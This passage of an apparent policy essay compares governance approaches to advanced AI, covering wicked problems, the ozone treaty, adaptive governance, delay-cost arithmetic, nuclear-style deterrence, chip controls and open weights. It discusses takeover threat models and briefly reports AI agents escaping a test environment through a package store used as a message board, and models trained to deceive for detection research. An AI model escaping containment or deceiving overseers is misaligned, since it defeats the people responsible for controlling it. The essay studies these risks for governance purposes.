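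The 95% can also change. A company that sees a rival cheat may do the same, which clusters the violations but also makes each company less likely to comply. An accident could make companies more likely to comply by frightening everyone at once.

Whether all developers have to comply depends on the kind of catastrophe. If one uncontrolled system could take over the world, a single developer's violation might be fatal, but if the danger came from many smaller harms that added up, compliance by 95% of developers might remove most of it. People who fear a sudden takeover therefore have more reason to be pessimistic about political tractability than people who fear gradual decline, even if they agree about how companies will behave.

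### Wicked and super wicked problems

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, two professors who studied planning, formally defined the term "wicked problem". In 1973 they contrasted wicked problems, which people can only keep re-solving, with the "tame" problems of science and engineering. Gruetzemacher lists ten properties of wicked problems and adds that these are aids to judgement, not tests. Arrhenius and Roussos find the usual criteria too vague. The table lists the ten properties in shortened form, with rough judgements of how each applies to three risks.

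| Property | Advanced AI | Climate change | Asteroid impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No definitive statement of the problem | Yes | Partly | No |
| No point at which the work is finished | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Solutions are better or worse, not right or wrong | Yes | Yes | No |
| No immediate test of a solution | Mostly | Yes | No |
| No chance to learn by trial and error | Partly | Partly | Partly |
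| No complete list of possible solutions | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Essentially unique | Yes | Yes | No |
| A symptom of another problem | Yes | Yes | No |
| Several explanations, each suggesting its own remedy | Yes | Yes | No |
| The planner has no right to be wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Asteroid impact is mostly tame, because astronomers can state the problem precisely and measure whether a deflection worked. AI looks wicked partly because people disagree about what the problem is. People worried about a takeover, about unemployment, or about a few companies gaining too much power would each fund different things. The last property fits all three risks, so it seems to measure the stakes rather than wickedness.

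Whether the problem counts as wicked also depends on how broadly people describe it. "Make advanced AI safe for society" has almost every property in the table, while "Stop this agent from reaching the internet" has almost none, since engineers can quickly test a solution. A wicked problem can therefore contain tame parts that are worth solving, though even if all of them were solved, people might still disagree about who should control the resulting AI.

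The political scientist Kelly Levin and colleagues proposed a further category, "super wicked problems", and set it out in a 2012 article on climate change. These have four features:

- Time is running out.
- No central authority controls the problem.
- The people trying to solve the problem are also causing it.
- Decision-makers give too much weight to short-term benefits, even when they have strong evidence of later harm.

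Climate change has all four features. Countries have no common government, the people who negotiate emission cuts also produce emissions, each year of delay makes the task harder, and governments tend to neglect the long-term danger. An asteroid threat has at most two. Time is short only if an asteroid is already on its way, and governments may neglect such a rare danger. But a single space agency could deflect an asteroid without a world authority.

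Gruetzemacher found all four features in artificial general intelligence. On timing, he cited a survey in which most experts expected it within a century, a much longer period than the one Amodei now worries about. He pointed out that no intergovernmental body was dedicated to making it safe, and that ordinary customers help pay for its development by buying AI products. The third feature fits even better now that the companies asking for a slowdown are the ones training the most capable models.

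He goes further and treats AI as several entangled super wicked problems. Automation could put many people out of work, for example, and they might elect a government that abandoned agreements on AI safety. Military competition could lead states to spy on or sabotage AI projects. These links are plausible, but they don't show that AI is more wicked than climate change, which also affects jobs, elections and wars.

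He also argues that the incentives differ because everyone gains from cooperation on climate change but not on AI. This is too simple, since a country that lives by selling oil could lose a great deal from cutting emissions, while every country would gain from preventing an AI takeover. The contrast works better for particular steps. A country that closes its coal plants at least gets cleaner air even if others do nothing, but if only one company stops training AI models, it may mostly benefit its competitors.

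Progress on a super wicked problem is still possible. Levin and colleagues recommended policies that would be hard to reverse and would gain supporters over time, such as a subsidy that creates an industry with a reason to defend it. This advice is useful for AI only if the early policies are good, because a bad policy can become just as hard to reverse.

### Testing the link with the ozone layer

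Kreienkamp and Pegram describe complex systems as "perhaps, governable", so they don't think complexity makes a problem intractable, but they do think it defeats the usual methods of international governance. They argue that those methods worked for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, because governments could reasonably isolate the problem from the systems around it. The treaty is a useful test of whether anyone could have known beforehand that the problem could be isolated.

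The Montreal Protocol first required richer countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. Within five years, governments had tightened this to an almost complete phase-out by 1996. They gave poorer countries more time and a fund to help with the cost, and they restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the treaty, and the world has phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. Gruetzemacher is therefore wrong to claim that history offers no examples of large-scale global cooperation.

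In the early 1980s, ozone depletion did not look like a simple problem. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and electronics, and many of them opposed regulation. Most models predicted a slow, modest loss of ozone, but in 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone above Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Researchers later found that reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds, which the models had left out, made the loss far worse. Someone assessing the problem in 1985 could have found all five of Fisher and Sandberg's features, from worldwide connections to sensitive dependence.

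Calling ozone "complicated" partly reflects hindsight. If people call a problem complicated whenever a treaty solves it and complex whenever a treaty fails, the labels don't explain why treaties succeed or fail. Kreienkamp and Pegram have a partial defence, because some of what made the ozone problem separable was visible before governments signed. One family of chemicals did most of the damage, a small number of companies made them, and people wanted refrigeration and deodorant rather than CFCs themselves. It was less certain that there would be good substitutes, although by 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, had come to support international limits.

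Climate change is a good comparison with ozone loss because it involves the same atmosphere and the same governments. Cutting carbon emissions has proved much harder than phasing out CFCs, mainly because almost the whole economy uses fossil fuels, while CFCs had limited uses. A defender of complexity theory could reply that this is exactly what connectivity means, and that is partly right. But the reply is about how many other things people must change to remove the cause of harm, which is narrower than the complexity of the whole system. Stopping CFC production removed the cause of ozone loss, however intricate the chemistry was.

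AI has some of the features that helped with ozone depletion, including few leading producers and a scarce input, but it lacks others, such as a good substitute. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold, but a less capable model is a worse product for many customers. A method that made AI both safer and more useful would be like a good substitute. The systems theorist Russell Ackoff, whom Gruetzemacher cites, called this "dissolving" a problem, which means changing the situation so that people no longer face the difficult choice.

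Cheating is also easier to detect with CFCs than with AI. In 2018 scientists reported that air samples from distant monitoring stations showed emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. A secret training run leaves no such trace in the air. The CFC violation also delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly, so governments had time to find the violators, but a single violation involving a sufficiently dangerous AI system might not give them that time.

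How easily society could do without an AI model depends on whether it is already in use. No hospital or power station relies on a model that has not yet been trained, so governments could delay it without taking away anything people already use. Once companies have built a model into thousands of products, withdrawing it would be more like giving up oil than changing the coolant in a refrigerator.

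## Governing AI as a complex risk

A government can delay a model with the least disruption before anyone relies on it, but that is also when people know least about what the model will do. Policy researchers call this the Collingridge dilemma. In *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues argue that AI is especially prone to it because laws change in small steps while AI systems develop exponentially. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) discusses a similar "evidence dilemma" and calls for rules that would still work under several rates of AI progress up to 2030.

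People who treat AI as a complex risk usually answer the dilemma with adaptive governance, in which governments act early and expect to revise their rules as evidence arrives. *Regulation fit for complexity*, from the Engineering X programme of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, urges regulators to accept that they "navigate rather than control" complex systems.

### Kreienkamp and Pegram's design principles

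Kreienkamp and Pegram would keep expert planning for complicated problems. For complex ones, they borrow the software design method of starting with a version that is good enough and improving it in response to what happens. Their principles supplement the older tools and fall roughly into four groups.

The first is making sense of the system, which means mapping how its parts affect one another and watching slow changes as well as fast ones. In a pandemic, anyone can see infections rise, but few people notice a health service gradually losing its ability to cope. An AI regulator could track reported incidents, which change fast, and the number of hospital staff who can still work without AI, which changes slowly. LaForge and colleagues favour a Global AI Observatory, a neutral scientific body that would assess risks and keep a database of incidents.

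The second is setting broad boundaries, where governments fix limits and leave people free within them. The European Union did something like this when it made COVID-19 recovery money conditional on environmentally sustainable investment but did not choose the projects. An equivalent for AI might be a rule that agents must not be able to copy themselves to computers outside their operators' control. Each company could decide how to comply, and independent testers would try to show that it had failed.

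The third group consists of experiments that can fail safely. Planners try several small measures at once, drop the ones that fail and expand the ones that work. Three hospitals could each test a different way of supervising an AI scheduling agent, with staff ready to take over and no connection between the three systems. Kreienkamp and Pegram value the overlap between trials, even though it looks wasteful, because one approach can make up for the failure of another. They also warn that a measure that succeeds in a local trial may not work on a larger scale.

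The last group concerns adjustment, especially at leverage points, where a small change has large effects. Some are minor details, like the routine reminder that led agents to read one another's notes in Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment. A regulator might therefore ask developers to test changes to standard instructions. LaForge and colleagues name computing power and training data as leverage points and propose shared public centres for both. These centres would weaken the largest companies' hold on AI, but they would also increase the number of developers who must follow safety rules.

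Governing a complex risk means continuing to adjust after the first intervention. Kreienkamp and Pegram suggest applying the Paris climate agreement's "pledge, review, and ratchet" system to global health. AI developers could likewise publish their safety commitments each year, let outsiders review them and promise not to weaken them the next year.

### Fisher and Sandberg's five conditions

Fisher and Sandberg start with the risks, whereas they complain that most proposals start with a favoured system of government and then apply it to the world's problems. From the risks, they derive five conditions that they consider necessary, but perhaps not sufficient, for any system of governing them. The measures in the last column are examples of how each condition might apply to AI.

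| Condition | What it requires | Possible AI measure |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Leaders accept that they usually can't have certainty or full control | A regulator publishes a range of forecasts with each rule |
| Flexibility and speed | Decisions keep up with sudden change | An official on call can suspend a model within hours, subject to later review |
| Integrated monitoring and action | People track key features and act on what they find | A serious alert stops an agent automatically until someone restarts it |
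| Cooperation and coordination | Individuals, organisations and countries work together | Developers tell one another about new kinds of failure within a day |
| Resilience and preparedness | Society invests in recovery or adaptation before a shock | Hospitals rehearse working without AI |

OpenAI's slowness in stopping its agent in September 2026, even after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert, illustrates why monitoring and action belong together.

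Monitoring can also go wrong when a measure becomes a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If a regulator penalises companies for every incident they report, they have a reason to report fewer. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, expects companies to split up or rebrand systems to avoid regulatory thresholds without making them much safer. A regulator could partly guard against this by keeping some of its tests secret and changing them often.

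Fisher and Sandberg then check 14 governance proposals against their conditions. They find that three meet all five:

- **A balance between control and emergence.** Thomas Choi and colleagues developed this idea for supply chains, in which too much control stifles innovation and too little makes work unpredictable.
- **Adaptive policies for deep uncertainty.** These are for cases where experts can't agree on how a system works, how likely the outcomes are or how to value them. Policymakers prepare to change course if conditions worsen.
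- **Dynamic adaptive policy pathways.** Planners map several possible courses of action and decide beforehand what will make them switch from one to another.

Two other approaches come close: resilience thinking, which aims to keep a system within safe limits while it changes, and the use of sensitive intervention points, which are much like leverage points. Fisher and Sandberg consider adaptive policies the most promising, but they know of no existing system of government that meets the conditions these policies require.

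The pathways method is the easiest to turn into a rule. Suppose a hospital lets AI agents propose changes to patients' prescriptions but requires a doctor to approve each one. Planners would ask when this safeguard might stop working (its "sell-by date"), for example because doctors start approving changes without reading them. The hospital could plant harmless test errors and agree in advance to halve the number of proposals per doctor if doctors miss more than one in ten. It would then not have to debate what to do after the safeguard had already weakened.

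Meeting the five conditions in theory is weak evidence that a method works. Fisher and Sandberg mostly ask whether each proposal is compatible with their conditions, and they give no example of any of the three preventing a global catastrophe. Managing suppliers is also easier than governing rival states, which have no common manager.

### Kolt and colleagues' three proposals

Kolt and colleagues make three proposals specifically for AI. The first is early and scalable intervention. If many banks use an automated trading tool with a dangerous flaw, regulators have to reach every bank and may have to act before the harm fully appears. Human inspectors may be too slow, so Kolt and colleagues think automated oversight may become necessary despite its own risks. Regulators could, for example, require developers to be able to restrict a dangerous function in every copy of a model they host, though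 this would not affect open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

Their second proposal is adaptive governance, in which institutions keep their overall goals but change their methods as they learn. Kolt and colleagues see advantages in open-ended standards because nobody can write a detailed rule for every contingency. For instance, a law could require "adequate containment" of dangerous models and let a regulator update the tests every six months. But companies couldn't be sure what would count as adequate, and a regulator under pressure from industry could use its discretion to make the tests easier.

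Finally, Kolt and colleagues want thresholds that permit action on incomplete evidence. They give the example of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. If interim results reveal a dangerous ability, policymakers may need to tighten safety standards without waiting for the final results. For example, a regulator could delay the model's release for 30 days, and the delay would end automatically unless further tests confirmed the danger.

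### How much delay can cost

Kolt and colleagues base their case for early action largely on Malcai and Shur-Ofry's *Using Complexity to Calibrate Legal Response to Covid-19* (2021). Courts often ask whether a restriction is proportionate to the harm it prevents. Malcai and Shur-Ofry propose an "inverse proportionality test" for harms that grow exponentially. Under this test, a strict measure may be easier to justify early, when the harm is least visible, than later, when it may no longer work.

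Britain's confirmed COVID-19 cases rose from 13 on 24 February 2020 to 677 two weeks later and 12,647 two weeks after that. Malcai and Shur-Ofry argue that closing the border in February could have helped contain the disease if the country had also traced contacts. By late March the virus was so widespread that keeping out a few more infected travellers would have made almost no difference.

An invented example shows what this could mean for AI. Suppose a harm starts at 1 unit and doubles every month. Stopping it at month 2 leaves 4 units of harm, while stopping it at month 8 leaves 256, so early action avoids 252 units. If early action costs 10 units and the chance that the harm really grows this way is p, early action pays on average when

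p × 252 > 10

which means when p is more than about 4%.

This calculation assumes that costs and harms are measurable in the same units, that early action stops the growth completely, and that the only alternative is to act at month 8. It also assumes that early action achieves nothing if the harm is not growing, and it leaves out the cost of acting later. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

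| Change to the example | Harm avoided by acting at month 2 | Chance of growth needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 252 | 4% |
| Early action works only half the time | 126 on average | 8% |
| The harm doubles every two months | 14 | 71% |
| The harm grows by 1 unit a month | 6 | Never pays |
| The alternative is to act at month 4 | 12 | 83% |

The last row matters because regulators can often learn something by waiting briefly. Suppose a two-month test would show whether the harm was growing, and regulators would spend the 10 units at month 4 only if it was growing. Acting at month 2 would then be worthwhile only if the chance of growth was above 45%. If the test took until month 8, that threshold would fall to about 4%. The example therefore supports funding faster tests at least as much as early restrictions.

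Real growth is seldom this regular. British cases rose 52-fold in the first two weeks but only 19-fold in the next two. Someone who expected another 52-fold rise would have predicted about 35,000 cases, almost three times the actual number. Epidemic forecasters also had poor information about how harmful an unchecked outbreak would be. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* points out that this made it very difficult to weigh the benefits of lockdowns against their harms.

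Planners also cannot assume that early measures will work. Greece locked down within two weeks and Spain after four, and a month into their outbreaks Greece had far fewer cases. Malcai and Shur-Ofry find the comparison suggestive but accept that other differences between the countries may explain it. *Mechanics of pandemics* warns that policymakers can overestimate the combined effect of several measures by adding up their separate effects. For example, suppose each computer hijacked by an AI agent leads to 1.8 more on average, and two safeguards each block a quarter of these attacks. If they block different attacks, the figure falls to 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks. If they block the same attacks, it falls only to 1.35 and the outbreak keeps growing.

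Many AI harms may not grow by repeated doubling. Hijacked computers can hijack others, but harm from a chatbot's bad medical advice probably rises with the number of people who follow it. Malcai and Shur-Ofry propose their test for risks that multiply, threaten whole systems and spread quickly. Regulators would need some evidence of spread before applying the test to AI, such as signs that each failure causes more than one other failure.

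### When benefits also compound

Kolt and colleagues argue that the costs of early action are often linear. This is plausible for an extra safety check, which costs about the same each time, but less so for a long delay to a technology whose benefits build on one another. If AI helps scientists develop better research tools, and those tools speed up the next discoveries, each extra month of a restriction could mean losing more benefits than the month before.

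In the invented example, suppose the cost of early action starts at 10 units and doubles every two months. After six months it reaches 80 units, and early action is worthwhile only if the chance of growing harm is above 32%. If the cost doubles every month, it reaches 640 units in the same six months, which is more than the harm avoided, so early action is not worthwhile however likely growing harm is.

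A supporter of early action could answer that delay usually postpones benefits, while a catastrophe might destroy them permanently. This argument is strong when the danger is extinction but weaker when the harms are recoverable, because delay can also cause permanent losses, such as the death of a patient whose treatment arrives too late. Either way, a fair comparison has to account for how both the harms and the lost benefits grow over time. Short restrictions that expire unless renewed are easier to defend because they leave less time for lost benefits to compound.

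### The precautionary principle

Kolt and colleagues offer their argument as a refinement of the precautionary principle. In a well-known 1990 version, ministers at a United Nations conference declared that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone measures against environmental harm. Stricter versions require anyone who wants to do something risky to prove first that it is safe. For example, before training a model, an AI developer might have to show that it could contain that model.

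Precaution can carry risks. Fisher and Sandberg cite research suggesting that pausing the use of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine over safety fears may have led to more deaths. They also describe a paradox raised by Steve Clarke, in which the precautionary principle might stop risky research that offers the only route to a solution. AI safety researchers face this problem when they train a model to deceive people in order to learn how to detect deception.

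The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a version of the precautionary principle limited to catastrophes. Under it, regulators should pay special attention to the worst cases even when they can't reliably judge the probability. Sunstein admitted that this was "lamentably vague", because it does not settle how much evidence is enough, how much costs should count or what to do with partial information about probability.

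The delay calculation clarifies the role of costs, but it still requires an estimate of the chance of growth. Suppose experts can only place that chance between 1% and 20%. In the original example, early action would be worth up to about 2.5 units at the low end and 50 at the high end. A regulator could immediately take measures costing 2 units, reject those costing 60, and look for better evidence about those in between.

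Decisions that risk extinction need a different rule, because extinction can't average out against smaller losses over many attempts. Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. If every option could end in extinction, a government could still use maxipok to prefer the one that made it least likely. The older maximin rule, which is to choose the option with the best worst case, would give no guidance in that case. But maxipok requires an estimate of the probability of extinction, and it offers little help in choosing between safe outcomes that differ greatly in how well people live.

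### Experiments that can't fail safely

Learning from failure helps only if the failure stays small, so Kreienkamp and Pegram tell planners to make sure that failures do little harm and can't spread. They mention gain-of-function experiments on dangerous pathogens, which may improve scientists' understanding of a disease but often make the pathogen more transmissible or deadly. Training a highly capable model to find out whether it is dangerous poses a similar problem.

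The hospital scheduling trials would be reasonably safe, since staff could notice a mistake, switch off the agent and reschedule the appointments. Releasing a model's weights is different because the developer can't recall the copies. A trial inside a closed test environment may be even harder to judge. It can look safe to fail only because nobody has yet found a way out like the package store that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026.

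Running many trials at once also becomes a weakness if one failure could be irreversible. Suppose each trial has a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a failure. If ten developers each run 50 independent trials, the chance of at least one irreversible failure is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

More trials would teach the developers more, but a single shared trial under stricter containment might be better. The advice is almost the opposite for problems where each failure does little harm.

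Paz recommends simulating policies before governments introduce them and treating each policy as a hypothesis. A regulator could, for example, simulate how companies might split up their training runs to stay below a limit on computing power. Simulations are safe and can expose obvious loopholes. But they include only the responses their designers allow for, and few designers would have allowed for a package store being used as a message board.

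Adaptive governance therefore needs some fixed limits. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) indirectly supports this. It defends rules that people revise as they learn, but accepts that some trajectories cannot be reversed by later intervention. Kreienkamp and Pegram's broad boundaries could define which experiments nobody should run without strong evidence of safety. Governments could also make the boundaries easier to tighten than to loosen. For example, one official might be able to halt a dangerous kind of training immediately, while restarting it would require an independent review. A mistaken halt would still do harm, but people could correct it.

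### Whether the principles are too general

Critics can reasonably object that much of this advice, such as to heed feedback and prepare, would suit almost any policy. Advice to cooperate and stay flexible is not enough for a minister to decide whether to allow a particular model. Kreienkamp and Pegram themselves say that their principles are "not intended to be prescriptive". Paz complains that people often use "complexity" merely as a label for difficulty or uncertainty.

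LaForge and colleagues ask whether thinking about complexity can lead to specific tools, and they propose several, including hotlines between rival governments and three layers of accountability: openness about AI products, voluntary standards backed by public pressure, and binding liability law. These proposals are concrete, but a government could adopt all of them without deciding whether AI is complex. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, and courts held manufacturers liable for dangerous products long before anyone applied complexity theory to AI.

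The same theory can also support opposite advice. Kolt and colleagues want early action because a harm may soon become too large to stop. LaForge and colleagues warn that policymakers who panic about a new AI ability could pass rules that lock in some of its more dangerous aspects. Both arguments depend on the idea that early choices are hard to reverse.

General principles can rule out bad designs even if they can't identify the best one. They count against a permanent rule with no review date, for example, and against a plan that works only if one forecast is right. LaForge and colleagues use similar reasoning to reject blanket protection from liability, because court cases reveal harms that lawmakers did not foresee. Making early measures temporary also reduces the conflict over timing. A 30-day delay to a release can stop a fast-growing harm without committing a country to the wrong rule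 for a decade.

The reply works only when someone turns a principle into a commitment that people could break. A commitment such as "The regulator will monitor AI agents and adapt as necessary" would permit almost anything. The hospital's rule is much more useful because anyone can check whether doctors missed more than one in ten planted errors and, if so, whether the hospital cut the number of proposals. Complexity theory can explain why the hospital should expect its safeguard to weaken, but the hospital has to choose the one-in-ten limit from its own evidence about how much harm missed errors do.

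## Governing AI as a weapon-like hazard or as an ordinary technology

Adaptive governance leaves open how strict the first rules should be. People who compare advanced AI to nuclear weapons want governments to limit who can build the most capable systems. People who see AI as a normal technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, would mostly leave development alone and prepare society for accidents and attacks. The two groups make some of the same recommendations but give opposite advice on other questions, including whether developers should be free to publish their models' weights.

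### Deterrence and nonproliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a detailed plan on a comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. The plan combines deterrence between rival states, nonproliferation (keeping dangerous technology away from terrorists and other rogue actors) and economic competition.

They call their form of deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence should expect rivals to disable the project, because they would be in danger whether that state kept control of the system or lost it. Rivals could begin by spying and then secretly corrupt the training data. If that failed, they could openly attack the data centre's power supply with malware or, as a last resort, bomb the site.

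Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists, because data centres above ground can't withstand modern missiles and underground ones would take three to five times as long to build. They want rivals to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as a 1972 treaty limited missile defences.

MAIM is harder to apply than mutual assured destruction, which threatens retaliation for a nuclear attack, an event nobody could overlook. Under MAIM, a government must judge how dangerous a rival's research is before the rival finishes it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections to help governments make this judgement. They also point out that training runs are unpredictable even without sabotage, which makes covert attacks easier to hide. But a government that doesn't realise a rival has sabotaged its project has no reason to be deterred, and one that suspects sabotage everywhere might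 mistake a software bug for an attack and retaliate. An attack on a data centre also cannot contain a system that has already copied itself elsewhere.

For nonproliferation, "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that governments "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence for each sale, and inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. The chips could also help to verify their location. A trusted server would send a chip a coded question and time the answer. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so if the signal gets to the chip and back within 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 km of the server, provided nobody has copied its secret key.

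Hendrycks and colleagues would protect model weights from terrorists but not from the strongest intelligence agencies, because they think that level of secrecy would take years to achieve and drive away foreign researchers. They also reject licences for developers because good safety practice changes too quickly, and prefer mandatory testing and legal liability. They see nonproliferation as a way to gain time to make society more resilient.

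### An international agency

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes stricter limits on who may build advanced AI. Companies would at first have to notify their government of any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and might later need regulators' approval before starting one. An International AI Agency would then make national rules consistent. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, it would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits.

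A "Secure Chips Agreement" would give countries a reason to join. Members would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. Chips go out of date so fast that no country could rely on a stockpile for long. The most important producing countries are the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A register of chips could start with reports from six companies.

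Belfield expects the agency to develop slowly. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but its model inspection agreement came only in the early 1970s. He also thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. Such an agency could still raise standards among its members but would offer little protection against an uncontrolled system built in China.

Other proposals include China from the start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. In May 2026, OpenAI supported creating a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026).

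Nuclear history suggests why membership matters. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. One of them concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. China could see a chips agreement among American allies as another Baruch Plan, and Belfield concedes that critics might call it unfair or antagonistic.

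An international agency might not prevent a crisis even if every country joined. Brundage draws this lesson from Iran in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*. The IAEA had monitored the country for decades, yet Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Inspectors can report what they find, but governments decide how to respond.

### Uranium, chips, weights and algorithms

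The nuclear analogy works better for some ingredients of AI than for others.

| | Enriched uranium | AI chips | Model weights | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the best models | No |
| Inspectors can count it | Yes | Yes, if they know where to look | Not once copies spread | No |
| Detectable at a border | Sometimes, by radiation | Not by radiation | No | No |
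| Cheap to copy | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Main civilian uses | Power, research and medicine | Almost anything | Almost anything | Almost anything |

The nuclear analogy is strongest for chips, before a model is trained. Like enriching uranium, training a leading model takes costly equipment and a lot of energy. The chip industry is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. Belfield reports that each kind of nuclear equipment under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on a single company. Only about 1 in 400,000 chips is among the best AI chips, so governments could control these without regulating the chips in phones and cars.

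*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, however, that chips are harder to track than uranium because they aren't radioactive. The analogy mostly fails once a model is trained, because a thief can copy its weights and leave the originals in place, which is impossible with uranium. The thief would still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it.

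Better algorithms also weaken chip controls over time. Scher and colleagues cite research suggesting that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If a model needs C operations today, an equally capable one would need this many after n years:

C / 3ⁿ

The proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and leave those below 10²² unmonitored. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability about threefold each year, an unmonitored run could match one a hundred times larger, at the threshold for the ban, after about 4.2 years. A single breakthrough can also bring years of ordinary progress at once. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold.

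For this reason the treaty would restrict research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues regret this and accept that some of their measures could help authoritarian governments, though they think an uncontrolled race would be more likely to do so. Their reasoning shows how a policy that starts by controlling a few factories can end up restricting what scientists may study. Uranium controls face much less of this pressure, because better methods do not cut the amount of uranium needed for a bomb by a factor of three every year.

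Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy is useful even where it fails, because we learn from working out why a nuclear policy would not suit AI, and that nuclear history makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Individual methods may also carry over even if the whole institution does not. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI equivalents. It finds that independent researchers could soon build a database of public information on AI development, like one the IAEA uses to check what countries tell it. Compulsory inventories of data-centre hardware look much less feasible, because no international body has the power to demand them.

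### Resilience and dispersed control

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI accidents are better compared to nuclear power than to nuclear weapons. Countries did not race to build unsafe reactors the way they raced to build bombs, because most of the damage from a reactor accident would fall on the country where it happened.

"AI as Normal Technology" mainly recommends resilience, with the strongest defences where attacks happen rather than inside the model. For example, a model can't determine from a request for a persuasive email whether the email will be used for marketing or fraud. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the fraud whether a person or a program wrote the message. Checks on orders for synthetic DNA would similarly help against bioterrorists, whether or not they use AI.

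They also want regulators to concentrate on how people use AI. A medical regulator already knows what can go wrong in a hospital, whereas a model's developer can't foresee every use. But regulators should not treat every use of AI in a sector alike. An insurer might use AI to read scanned forms or to reject claims, and only the second use determines whether a customer gets paid.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat better evidence as a policy goal in its own right. They complain that researchers know strikingly little about how criminals use AI, and that the AI Incident Database depends on what journalists choose to report. They propose funding more research and requiring companies to disclose more about how people use their systems and how those systems fail.

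Finally, they oppose policies that concentrate control of AI, partly because products built on one model share its flaws. They compare this danger to the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ali suggests treating dominant computing companies as governments once treated railways, with rules that stop them from favouring some customers over others.

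Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, accept that restricting access to advanced models may help in the short run, and call chip export controls a "modest" measure. They object to going much further because the techniques for building AI are widely known and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, a government would have to control more and more of what people may publish. They cite past US restrictions on encryption, which led to a criminal investigation of a programmer who released encryption software. The restrictions were later rolled back, and encryption now protects online banking.

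Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their own policy, resilience, also has a serious practical problem. Schools, hospitals, power companies and many government agencies would all have to improve their defences, and the two researchers call the American record on such work underwhelming. Unlike a chip rule, which can start with six companies, a resilience programme may fail in the thousands of places that most need it.

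### Resilience against a loss of control

The strongest argument against relying on resilience is that it assumes people will still be able to respond. A hospital can restore its records after an ordinary cyberattack, but an AI system that had taken control might prevent any recovery. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that there may be only one chance to avoid such a loss of control. Scher and colleagues add that defences that would eventually work can still come too late, because attackers may get a new ability before anyone has repaired the systems it threatens.

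Narayanan and Kapoor reply that secure infrastructure would also limit a misaligned system, since the system would have to get through the same defences as a human attacker. Defenders can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect deception. They add that nonproliferation could make matters worse by encouraging developers to build centralised systems with more autonomy and more access to private data.

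They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further observations resolved the uncertainty.

Comparing AI to the asteroid is helpful, but it doesn't favour waiting. The astronomers had seven years to collect evidence, and observing the asteroid didn't make it more dangerous. Nobody knows when AI might cause a catastrophe, and researchers may have to build more capable, potentially more dangerous systems to learn how such systems behave.

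Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that policymakers pursue measures such as open release only "cautiously" and be ready to change course if AI develops differently than expected. This is a reasonable answer if the danger becomes visible gradually, but a much weaker one if a takeover comes with little warning or developers have already published weights that nobody can recall.

### The conflict over open weights

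The two approaches conflict most directly over open-weight release. Hendrycks and colleagues would prohibit it for any model with the skills of an expert virologist, because users could remove the safeguards and nobody could monitor what they did. Narayanan and Kapoor see open models as a way to increase competition, help safety researchers and give defenders better tools. They also object to removing dangerous skills from models, because being able to find flaws in a power company's software also helps in fixing them.

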